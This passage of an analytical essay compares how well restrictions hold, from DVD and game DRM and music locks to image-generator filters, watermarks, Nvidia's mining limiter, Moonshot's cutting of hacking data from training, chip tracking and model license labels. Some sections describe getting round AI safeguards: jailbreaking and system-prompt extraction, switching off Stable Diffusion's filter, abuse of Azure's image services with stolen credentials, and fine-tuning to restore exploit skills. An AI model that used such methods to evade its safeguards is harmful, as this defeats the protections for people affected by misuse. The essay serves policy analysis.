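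Hosting companies could also repeat the pattern of the browser years. Most people will use whatever model an app or cloud service offers them, and governments can give those companies orders, as Anthropic's customers found out in June. A group that has downloaded a capable model and has access to a few dozen chips can ignore such an order. Smaller models, some of them trained on the output of large ones, need only a single chip or a good laptop, so the comparison with PGP fits them much better.

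## Measured effects of digital locks on films, music and games

While the US government was limiting exports of encryption, film studios and record labels were starting to use it to restrict their own customers through digital rights management (DRM). Publishers track their sales closely, so economists can estimate how much money a lock is worth and how revenue changes when it fails.

### The DVD lock and the law behind it

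DRM usually works by encrypting the content and giving the keys only to makers of approved players. The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) describes how film studios did this with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which electronics and computer companies helped them develop in 1996. Each DVD held a scrambled film. A manufacturer paid a fee for a set of player keys and promised to keep them secret and to stop its players from sending the film to a recording device. Customers could watch the film but couldn't copy it with their computer's copy function.

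The promise gave the studios a say in the design of every approved player. But anyone who owned a disc and a player had both the scrambled film and the keys, so a skilled person could eventually work out how to unscramble it.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans breaking a digital lock and distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. The ban on tools addresses a problem that Biddle and colleagues later described, in which one expert's work lets everyone else get past the lock. It also lets a studio sue before anyone has copied a film. The law covers weak locks too. When defendants argued that CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, didn't "effectively" control access because a teenager had defeated it so easily, the trial judge dismissed the argument as spurious.

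### A court victory that left the program online

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met on the internet produced DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. He was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux, which had no licensed one. By the end of the year hundreds of websites had posted the program. Film studios wrote to many of them demanding its removal, but some refused.

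In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had posted DeCSS with an article about it. The court quickly ordered him to take the program down. He obeyed, but kept his links to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it. In August the judge, Lewis Kaplan, banned the links too. The appeals court rejected Corley's free-speech objections and upheld the order in November 2001.

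Both courts knew that the order wouldn't remove DeCSS from the internet. The Second Circuit remarked that the program was still widely available more than two years after its release. Kaplan hoped the order would at least warn others.

The order worked against Corley because he was a known magazine publisher with an American address. An electronics company that sold DVD copiers would have been just as easy to sue, so the law could keep such machines out of shops even while DeCSS was free to download. The number of websites offering DeCSS is weak evidence of how many people used it, and the trial court had only indirect evidence that the program had increased film piracy.

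### What an early failure costs a game

The evidence is better for computer games. Many publishers protect their PC games with Denuvo, a commercial lock that has often taken pirates weeks or months to defeat. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

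Comparing locked games with unlocked ones could mislead, because publishers may choose to lock the games they expect to sell best. Volckmann instead compared locked games that pirates had cracked at different times. This works only if the timing is unrelated to how well a game would have sold anyway. According to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, pirates didn't crack more expensive or better-rated games any faster than others. TechSpot adds that popularity and genre didn't predict the timing either. Among games that pirates had chosen to attack, an early crack seemed to be luck. With only 86 games, though, Volckmann could have missed a weak pattern.

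WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have with the lock intact. A crack after six weeks cost about 5 percent, and one after 12 weeks cost almost nothing. A game that would have earned $10 million therefore loses about $2 million if it is cracked in its release week, but about $500,000, or three quarters less, if the lock lasts six weeks.

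Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo on a game for more than three months, since it can cause technical problems and players dislike it. Publishers such as Ubisoft and Electronic Arts remove it some months after launch, according to TechSpot.

TechSpot also reports that Denuvo protected about 15 percent of revenue on average, but that is not the same as the profit from using it. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the comparison measures the revenue lost to a crack but not the sales lost when players avoid a game because it has Denuvo. The publisher also has to pay for Denuvo.

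These figures describe locks that were usually still unbroken at launch, but in 2026 some games were cracked before release. A cracked version of *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* was circulating on June 7, more than a month before the game's release, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and several other big games leaked early. The retailer Galaxus argues in an article that Denuvo is no longer justified if pirates can get around it before launch, because it then slows down paying customers' computers without protecting the first weeks of sales. That follows from Volckmann's results, although no known study has measured how the 2026 leaks affected sales.

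### What record labels gained by giving up the lock

Record labels later did the opposite and removed their digital locks, known as DRM. A song bought from Apple's iTunes store in 2003 would play on any iPod in the household but was hard to move to another computer. EMI, one of the four major labels, dropped DRM from its whole catalog in April 2007, and the other three didn't fully follow until April 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) uses this two-year gap to compare EMI's digital sales with those of the other labels, in a sample of 5,864 albums.

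A recession or a new music player would have affected all four labels, so it would not distort the comparison. A trend specific to EMI could, so Zhang checked whether EMI's albums had already been gaining on the others before April 2007 and found no clear sign of it. She left out albums released after the change, and she adjusted for each album's sales in physical stores in case it was becoming more popular for some other reason. EMI's decision had also surprised the industry. One flaw is that the other labels began selling part of their catalogs without DRM on Amazon in the fall of 2007. Some albums in the comparison group were therefore partly unlocked, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was.

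Dropping DRM raised digital music sales by about 10 percent. The gain came from obscure albums. Those that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30 percent, while those that had sold over a million showed no significant change. Zhang cautions that the estimate for these hits is imprecise and compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a quarter. This least certain estimate covers albums that made up 69 percent of all sales in the sample.

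Zhang attributes the increase in sales to people discovering unfamiliar music once their friends could share it. She tested this on musicians, such as Al Green, who had recorded for both EMI and another label. Their lesser-known albums from the other label also sold better after EMI removed its locks. Those albums were still locked, so something other than a more useful file must have attracted buyers.

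Digital locks seem to have helped games and hurt at least some music, and the most likely reason for the difference is that the music lock did not delay copying. Anyone who wanted to copy a new album could usually do so from the CD, whereas a Denuvo game had no unlocked edition on sale. The average album in Zhang's data sold about ten times as many physical copies a month as digital ones. Barney Wragg, who had run EMI's digital operations, told her that no form of DRM had ever protected against flagrant piracy.

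### What a delay is worth for an AI model

Denuvo pays off because a game earns so much of its revenue in its first weeks. Income from an AI model may be similarly concentrated. If competitors match a model within six months, customers will pay extra for it mainly during those months, and a lock that lasted that long would protect most of its commercial lead. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day has no such protection. It could protect its early sales by offering the model only on its own servers at first and publishing the weights later.

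Harm from misuse doesn't have to decline after release the way sales do. A faked picture of a colleague is as hurtful in the fifth month after a model's release as in the first week. Suppose misuse of a new model would do the same amount of harm every month, and a competitor will publish an equally capable, unrestricted model after six months. A lock that holds for two months then prevents a third of the harm the first model could have added, and even a perfect lock prevents nothing after six months. If an equivalent unrestricted model is already available, the lock is as redundant as the one on EMI's downloads.

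Delay is more valuable if somebody uses the time. When a model is good at finding security holes, partners with early access, such as those Anthropic chose for Mythos 5, can fix some of the holes before attackers get the same help. It is harder to see how the colleague could use two months' warning.

The sales studies are also of little help in judging uses where one breach is enough to cause a disaster. Even games cracked in their first week lost only about 20 percent of their revenue, which a publisher may survive. But revenue is a total across many customers, so it can't measure the harm that one determined person might do.

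Another reason not to apply Volckmann's 20 percent estimate to misuse is that it depends on players buying a game when they can't find a cracked copy. People who want to do what a model's developer forbids have no legal copy to buy, so they have more reason to keep looking.

### Anti-circumvention law and hosted models

The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks can also hinder lawful activities, so every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. Existing exemptions include car repair and good-faith security research. In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters asked for it to cover research on harmful outputs in general.

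The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress refused it that October. The researchers had complained about account requirements, limits on how many requests they could send, and safeguards that block certain answers. The Office thought these obstacles came from providers' control over their own servers and had little to do with copyright law. A DMCA exemption would not restore an account that a provider had closed. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said that the refusal was not a judgment on the value of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

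The U.S. Copyright Office also thought that jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, was unlikely to count as breaking a digital lock. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on exemptions, disagreed in one case. It believed that getting a model to reveal instructions it had been trained to keep secret would break the law, and it supported an exemption.

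Researchers did not get the protection they had asked for, but the Office's reasoning doesn't help providers either. If jailbreaking doesn't break a digital lock, a provider can't use the law that stopped Corley to stop someone from publishing a jailbreak. The Office was advising on an exemption, so a court could still interpret the statute differently.

The Office limited its analysis to hosted systems. Supporters of the exemption had cited a study that found independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models, because researchers could run them without risking their accounts. A developer that encrypted the weights it distributed would again face the question of whether anyone owns a copyright in them, since the DMCA protects only locks on copyrighted works.

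Microsoft nevertheless included a DMCA claim when it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It accused them of using credentials stolen from its customers to reach the AI services on its Azure cloud, produce harmful images despite the safeguards, and sell access to others. In February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The suit is a poor test of whether safeguards count as locks, because Microsoft also relied on federal hacking and racketeering laws, and using stolen credentials can be illegal even if the DMCA doesn't apply. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on, but Microsoft had already cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

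## Filters, watermarks and limiters in AI frameworks and graphics drivers

There is much less data on filters in image generators and limiters in graphics drivers than on copy protection for games and music. Software companies seldom offer the same product with and without the restriction, and most people run the software on their own machines. Researchers can usually find out whether a restriction is still in place and how people got around it, but not how much unwanted use it prevented.

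How easily users can remove a restriction depends on what they receive. Anyone can edit the scripts published with an open-weight model. Photoshop comes only as compiled code, which is harder to edit, and a graphics driver may also have to pass checks in the chip.

### A filter with an off switch

The safety filter in Stable Diffusion's 2022 release compares each generated image with a built-in list of concepts and blacks it out if its resemblance to any of them passes a threshold. The developers published the program without revealing what was on the list. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the list and found that the filter targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore.

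Rando and colleagues wanted developers to document future filters fully so that others could improve them. Secrecy had kept honest app developers from learning about the gaps, and it did not protect the filter, because people could remove it without knowing what was on the list. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which many developers use to run image models, includes the filter but lets them turn it off with one setting. Two years after the release, *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes an alternative filter, noted that the blocked concepts were still undocumented.

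Even when the filter was on, it flagged only 40 percent of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe, according to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which volunteers tried to get harmful pictures out of image generators. This was a harsh test, since the volunteers were looking for failures and some of the pictures were violent rather than sexual.

False alarms also give people a reason to remove a filter, even if they don't want what it blocks. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a large set of pictures generated from single terms. The filter blacked out 4,620 of them, about one in 57, including some for "system clock". Some of the terms were obscene, so the rate for ordinary requests was probably lower. Still, someone who makes hundreds of pictures a day could trigger the filter often enough to look for the setting that turns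 it off.

### What became of the watermark

A filter leaves no trace in the pictures it lets through, so nobody can tell from an app's ordinary output whether the app has one. The invisible watermark in the same release is easier to study because it slightly changes the pixels in a way that a detection program can recognize.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They searched the saved pictures, the documentation and any available code for signs of marking. One of their tools detects the watermark used by Stability AI and by Black Forest Labs, another developer of open image models.

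They found some machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, including those that marked only some of their pictures:

| Where the system's model comes from | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, reached over the internet | 15 | 6 |
| A model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Someone else's model under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 |

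The most common mark was a note in the file's metadata, which anyone can delete. Only eight systems used an invisible watermark. Two were Google's and Stability AI's own services. The other six used the open-source watermark, which their providers didn't disclose, and five had it in only some of their pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't detect it in many other systems built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. The demonstration tools on Hugging Face's pages for three versions of Stable Diffusion produced unmarked pictures.

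These losses may have been unintentional. In Stable Diffusion's release, a script adds the watermark after the picture is finished, so a developer who takes only the weights and runs them with a different program loses it without noticing. The six providers that didn't mention the watermark may also have gotten it without trying, by reusing code that adds it. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend building the watermark into the way the model generates a picture. Downstream developers would then no longer need to do extra work to keep it, and removing it would take effort.

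Who controls the weights does not fully explain the difference between 8 of 10 systems and 11 of the other 40. Many of the companies that mark their pictures also run a search engine or a social network, so they have their own reasons to want to recognize AI pictures. Smaller companies sometimes have the opposite incentive. Nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on their pictures, and five of those let users avoid it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

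The audit covers only early 2025, and without a similar count from 2022 it can't show how quickly the watermark disappeared. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed marks that providers kept secret, and they may have lost some metadata when a system had no download button. They read the European Union's AI Act as placing the duty to mark pictures on the providers of apps and websites, which most often had no mark, rather than on the developers of the models.

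### Banknotes in Photoshop and GIMP

In early 2004 Adobe admitted that its image editor Photoshop contained a hidden banknote detector. A customer had complained in a support forum that the program behaved oddly when opening a picture of a $20 bill, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. A group of 27 central banks had offered the detector free to hardware and software companies. The BIS (2004), an international bank owned by central banks, announced that several leading manufacturers had adopted the detector voluntarily.

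The central banks refused to explain how the detector worked because they feared counterfeiters would defeat it. Even Adobe didn't get the source code, according to Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004). Murdoch, a security researcher, studied the detector by feeding it altered pictures of banknotes. He found that it didn't rely on the pattern of small circles that color photocopiers detect, and he never managed to trigger a false alarm. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they produced too many false alarms.

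The detector was not hard to get around. Murdoch had heard that a picture of two notes side by side might be enough to evade it, and thought Photoshop could fairly easily be altered to skip the check. A counterfeiter could also have kept using an older version of the program. But the detector has lasted. Adobe's help page *Photoshop and CDS* still says that Photoshop won't open detailed images of banknotes, and the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) confirmed that central banks continue to use such systems.

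Adobe's restriction probably lasted because few people gain anything by removing it. Adobe's product manager said the average consumer would never encounter it. Many customers complained, but they were mostly worried about censorship and what Adobe might block next, such as copyrighted or adult pictures. Lessig expected people to leave restrictions of this kind alone, as they do with spam filters.

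GIMP, a free, open-source image editor, had no banknote detector. The Irish Times reported in *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* that in 2004 the European Central Bank wanted the EU to require makers and importers of hardware and software to include one. In *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*, the journalist McCullagh (2004) objected that such a rule assumes that users can't modify their software and that its makers are subject to European law. He expected that anyone compiling GIMP could easily leave the detector out.

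Keeping the detection software secret would also have been a problem. Counterfeiters could have studied the central banks' source code if GIMP's developers had published it, and users could have deleted the detector if it had been included as a sealed module. When people on a cryptography mailing list discussed whether the developers would get the software, the activist Gilmore (2004) suggested that they write their own module, which would recognize a banknote and only display a small symbol.

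Photoshop and GIMP do similar work, and only Photoshop blocks images of banknotes, but the effect of that check is hard to measure by comparing them because nobody knows how many counterfeiters switched to GIMP to avoid it. Some printers used the detector too, so a counterfeiter who did switch might still have failed. Those printers printed about an inch of the note, followed by the address of a website with the rules on reproducing money. Low levels of home counterfeiting would therefore be poor evidence that the check in Photoshop works.

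### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 card for computer games. Graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning coins by performing huge numbers of calculations. To keep some cards for gamers, Nvidia made the new card run at about half speed when mining Ethereum.

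A miner couldn't remove this limit by editing a script. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia had told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing". It required a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, the basic software stored on the card.

Nvidia then accidentally removed the limit. In March 2021 it released a test version of its driver that let the card mine at 45 to 50 million calculations per second instead of 25 million. Nvidia told TechRadar (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*) that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". It withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that people could still download it elsewhere. The limit had lasted less than a month. The secure exchange did not prevent this, because the driver came from Nvidia itself.

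Miners had far more to gain from bypassing the limiter than someone has from bypassing a filter that blacks out a picture of a clock. For a miner with 100 limited cards, doubling their speed was worth as much as buying another 100, which would have cost $32,900 at the list price, while installing a driver takes a few minutes per machine.

Nvidia sold later cards with a revised limiter. Developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed in 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had failed to improve the supply of cards, and that demand fell only because Ethereum mining ended and cryptocurrency prices crashed.

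That conclusion may underrate the later limiters. Prices depended on many things, and nobody knows how many cards miners would have bought without a limit. Miners want to earn back the price of a card quickly, so a limiter that holds for a year could deter some of them even if it eventually fails. The conclusion is better supported for the first version, which protected the RTX 3060 for only a few weeks.

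### Leaving hacking out of the training

Filters, watermarks and limiters work outside the model. A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model's weights, so that there is no separate safeguard to remove.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own apps and servers from October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test by British and American government institutes, found that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, hadn't stopped it from carrying out cyberattack tasks, so Moonshot had reason not to rely on teaching the new model to refuse.

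Moonshot therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. It also trained a version without the cuts, which makes this one of the few cases with a direct comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
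| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. If Moonshot made the cuts only in the later training, K3.1 Pro would have kept whatever K3 had already learned.

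Moonshot said it didn't want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded by its own test, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. But the cuts probably prevented few attacks, because anyone who wanted the stronger tool could download DeepSeek's model. The test measures only what a model can do, so it can't establish whether anyone gave up on an attack.

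People who have the weights can try to teach the model what its developer left out. *Data-Centric Benchmarking of Exploit Generation in LLMs* (Chen, 2026) trained a small open-weight model on carefully chosen examples and improved the quality of its exploits by more than 42.5 percent. With a simple method for rejecting bad answers, the model rivaled some proprietary ones. Nobody had filtered its original training data for the experiment, so the result is only indirect evidence about models like K3.1 Pro, but it suggests that someone with good examples of a missing skill can restore it.

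Restoring a skill still takes more work than switching off a filter, though in both cases only one person has to do it. That person must collect the examples and pay for the training, which is expensive for a model with almost three trillion parameters and cheap for one that fits on a single chip.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, so that smugglers can't take them to China unnoticed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of data centers, statements by the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips.

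One design for such a signal relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. But the smuggler could try to extract the key and leave it on an ordinary computer near the server while sending the chip elsewhere.

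If every chip has its own key, extracting one doesn't unlock the others, so the system would not have the weakness that Biddle and colleagues described. A flaw in the firmware would still affect every chip that runs it, and the driver Nvidia released by accident shows that the manufacturer can create such a flaw itself. Smugglers also have at least as much reason as miners to look for such a flaw, since the chips are worth far more.

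The industry disagrees with the bill's sponsors about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and even if Nvidia can build the check, smugglers may be able to defeat it.

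Security is another objection. Nvidia has argued publicly that remote switches for disabling chips would give hackers something to attack. A check that only reports a chip's location is less dangerous than an off switch, but the servers that collect the reports would store the locations of the world's AI data centers, which a foreign intelligence service might want.

A location check also does little to control what people use the chip for. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country over the internet would pass it, a gap that the Commerce Department's November rule is meant to close. Restricting use would be harder than it was with Ethereum mining, which repeats a single calculation that a driver could detect, because training a model to find security holes involves the same arithmetic whether it is for a bank or a thief.

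Congress was still considering legislation on chip sales as of December 3, 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill.

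## Whether license terms are passed on to derived models and applications

Researchers can count license labels because developers post them publicly, whereas they can't watch people switch off filters on their own machines. Hugging Face, where developers publish most open-weight models, shows a license tag on each model's page. GitHub, the largest site for source code, holds many of the programs built on those models. By comparing the two sites, researchers can measure how often developers keep a model's license label when they fine-tune the model or write an app that uses it.

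### How many models carry use restrictions

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) counted 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024. RAIL licenses, which forbid certain uses, covered 41,700 of them (24 percent), up from 209 in September 2022. Another 3,566 had Meta's Llama 2 license, which also forbids certain uses. Together, models with use restrictions made up 26 percent of licensed models.

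In 2025 the share was 12.1 percent, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. This must be a share of licensed models, as in 2024, so the fall isn't due to a different base. The study covered 1.7 million models, of which only about 650,000 had a license, and it gives open-source licenses a share of 61.5 percent. That share of all 1.7 million would be over a million models, far more than had any license. The number of models with use restrictions grew from about 45,000 to about 78,000, while the number under open-source licenses grew much faster.

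The size of the fall is less certain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses license tags collected from the same site in April 2025 and classes 19 percent of 605,367 licensed models as having AI-specific licenses, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. The two teams probably classified some custom licenses differently. By either count, the number of models with use restrictions rose, but their share of licensed models fell.

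These counts don't measure how many developers decided to restrict their models. When a hobbyist fine-tunes someone else's image generator and keeps the OpenRAIL tag, the total goes up by one, although the hobbyist has only done what the original license requires. Image generators were the largest group of RAIL models in January 2024 because so many developers had built on Stable Diffusion. Counting models also gives a hobbyist's upload the same weight as BLOOM. When McDuff and colleagues counted downloads instead, RAIL dropped from second place to fourth, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licenses.

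### Most derived models keep the label

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used Hugging Face's records of which model came from which to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. They compared the license tags of a parent model and a model derived from it in 320,065 pairs. The tags differed in about 48,000 pairs, or 15 percent.

The license changes mostly went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent of the changes were from an earlier license to a later one. The license for Google's Gemma models came first, followed by two Llama licenses and two OpenRAIL licenses, and most of the licenses at the other end were permissive or copyleft. When a model derived from a Gemma model had a different license tag from its parent, the new tag was most often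 Apache 2.0 or MIT.

This drift is more likely to involve real breaches than a missing label on an app, because someone who uploads a derived model is distributing weights. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* let people add their own terms to a derived model if these don't conflict with Google's. Google's terms also forbid the uses listed in a separate policy, whereas Apache 2.0 permits any use. A developer who put a derived Gemma model under Apache 2.0 alone would be offering permission that Google never gave. An Apache 2.0 tag doesn't prove a breach, though, since the developer may have included Google's terms elsewhere on the page.

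Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because someone who picks a familiar license without checking the parent's will often pick Apache or MIT. The researchers found other signs that people put little work into derived models' pages. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models have a description containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

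The 85 percent is an average over all licenses, including Apache and MIT, which give developers of derived models little reason to change the license. The share that kept the original terms could be considerably lower among derivatives of models under the Gemma or OpenRAIL licenses.

### Applications rarely show the model's license

Jewitt and colleagues also traced models into the software that uses them. They selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they used a program to analyze each file's structure and look for about 11,000 patterns of code that load or run a model. This left 136,375 repositories (project folders on GitHub) that used 6,999 of the models. They then ran ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts, on each repository's license files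 and compared the licenses it found with the model's license tag.

The study could classify both the model's and the repository's license for 362,424 links between the two. Under its rules, 128,568 of these links, or 35.5 percent, had a license conflict. In 84.9 percent of the conflicts, a repository with a permissive license used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to a repository that also had an AI-specific license.

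The 0.4 percent can be compared with the figures for other licenses. Permissive licenses made up 91.1 percent of all the repository licenses in these chains and 91.9 percent of those that followed a permissive model, so an app was hardly more likely to be permissive if its model was. Developers seem to choose a license for their own code without giving much thought to the model's. Copyleft is an exception, since it made up about 6 percent of the repository licenses but 25.3 percent of those that followed a copyleft model.

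### One set of links, three conflict rates

Whether two licenses count as conflicting depends on the rules a researcher applies. Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two other compatibility tables. They found conflicts in 1.1 percent of the links using a table from an earlier academic study, and in 3.2 percent using one from the European Commission's licensing tool.

Those tables were designed for ordinary software licenses, which don't restrict use. Jewitt and colleagues added rules for AI-specific licenses after finding that these commonly require an app to include the model's terms. Without conflicts involving models under AI-specific licenses, their rate would fall from 35.5 percent to about 5 percent, close to the European figure. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from how the tables treat AI-specific licenses.

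The low rates are misleading because they come from a table that ignores use restrictions, so they miss cases where those restrictions were dropped. But the high rate counts every app that has a permissive label and uses a use-restricted model as a conflict, and many of those apps may not have broken any terms.

### What an MIT label on an app covers

A developer who chooses the MIT license for an app is licensing their own code, which OpenRAIL licenses don't forbid. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an app's own code may be under a different license if the developer includes the model's terms. An app can therefore have an MIT license for its code and a separate notice about the model, perhaps on a page that the license scan didn't cover.

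In many cases the repository probably doesn't contain the model. Jewitt and colleagues searched for names such as "microsoft/codebert-base", which a program typically uses to download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. The duty to pass on OpenRAIL restrictions applies to people who distribute the model, and a developer who publishes only its name has a good argument that they don't distribute it.

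The terms may even reach the user directly. *Don't Trust the Label*, a 2026 audit by the same research group, found that 314 of 321 apps with a known license had dropped the license label of BigCode's StarCoder. But someone who installs one of these apps and has it download the model from BigCode's page must still accept BigCode's license first.

This doesn't help when the developer runs the app as an online service, like C in the earlier example. C's users never visit the model's page, so C has to bind them to the restrictions itself. It would do this in its terms of service rather than in a GitHub repository, so researchers would have to read the terms of thousands of websites to find out how often companies like C comply.

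### Losing notices that nobody objects to

Developers might drop use restrictions because they dislike them. This can be tested by checking whether they also drop terms that take almost no effort to follow. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checks this for the notices that MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require.

The notice was usually missing from the start. Among 4,077 models with one of these labels, 95.8 percent didn't include the full license text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations on Hugging Face, seven (1.5 percent) had both. By contrast, 74.2 percent of the apps on GitHub had both for their own code.

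The researchers then searched for the copyright notices of the few models that had both in the apps that used those models. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 percent. Some of the other apps may not have needed it, because they too only download the model. Still, hardly anyone objects to crediting a model's creators, and most apps leave out the notice anyway, so the near-total loss of use restrictions is weak evidence that app developers reject them. Most developers seem not to think about a model's license when they publish an app.

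The two websites may encourage different habits. On GitHub, developers conventionally put the license in its own file, which stays with the project when someone copies it. On Hugging Face, they usually choose a tag from a list without adding the text. Leaving out the text matters more for an OpenRAIL license than for MIT, because the OpenRAIL text lists the forbidden uses, and someone who copies only the tag doesn't pass that list on. The audit didn't cover OpenRAIL models, but if their developers have the same habit, even the 85 percent of derived models that keep their parent's tag may often lack the terms.

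### License laundering from data to app

*Don't Trust the Label* traces chains from a dataset through a model trained on it to an app. The researchers use "license laundering" to mean that a work with a license is derived from one without, or that one type of license replaces another. Of the 232,270 chains they found, 62.3 percent included at least one dataset, model or app with no clear license.

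For example, 1,656 apps in the study use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps programs compare the meanings of sentences. The model is labeled Apache 2.0. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three require people to share adapted versions under the same terms. Whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on it is unsettled, so the Apache label may be legally sound, but the apps' developers can't tell from the label whether it is.

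The researchers analyzed license types separately in the 87,639 chains where every work had a known license:

| License type | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to app |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific, such as OpenRAIL or Llama | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft, such as the GPL | 0.9% | 39.0% |

The 4.2 percent is about ten times the 0.4 percent that Jewitt and colleagues found a year earlier, but the increase doesn't show that developers became more careful. The later audit includes only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 percent of the models on Hugging Face. It also counts each pairing of a model and an app once for each of the model's training datasets, so models trained on many datasets count more.

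The contrast between the two rows is more informative. The researchers point out that software tools have supported copyleft for decades. Many companies use programs that scan a product's components and warn about GPL licenses. These programs check the lists of packages that software installs, but they don't trace a model from Hugging Face into an app on GitHub. An app developer may therefore get a warning about a small GPL library but none about a model with a list of forbidden uses. Developers would probably keep more license labels if tools also traced models, because most of the losses seem to come from inattention.

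### Labels and conduct

All these audits examined labels and not how anyone used a model, so they can't show how often people break use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed* describes a similar limit in existing scanners, which can detect that a program uses a restricted model but not what the program is for. It suggests techniques such as fingerprints and watermarks for recognizing a model or its output, and public places to report violations. Even a perfect fingerprint would only identify the model, so someone would still have to judge whether the license allows the use.

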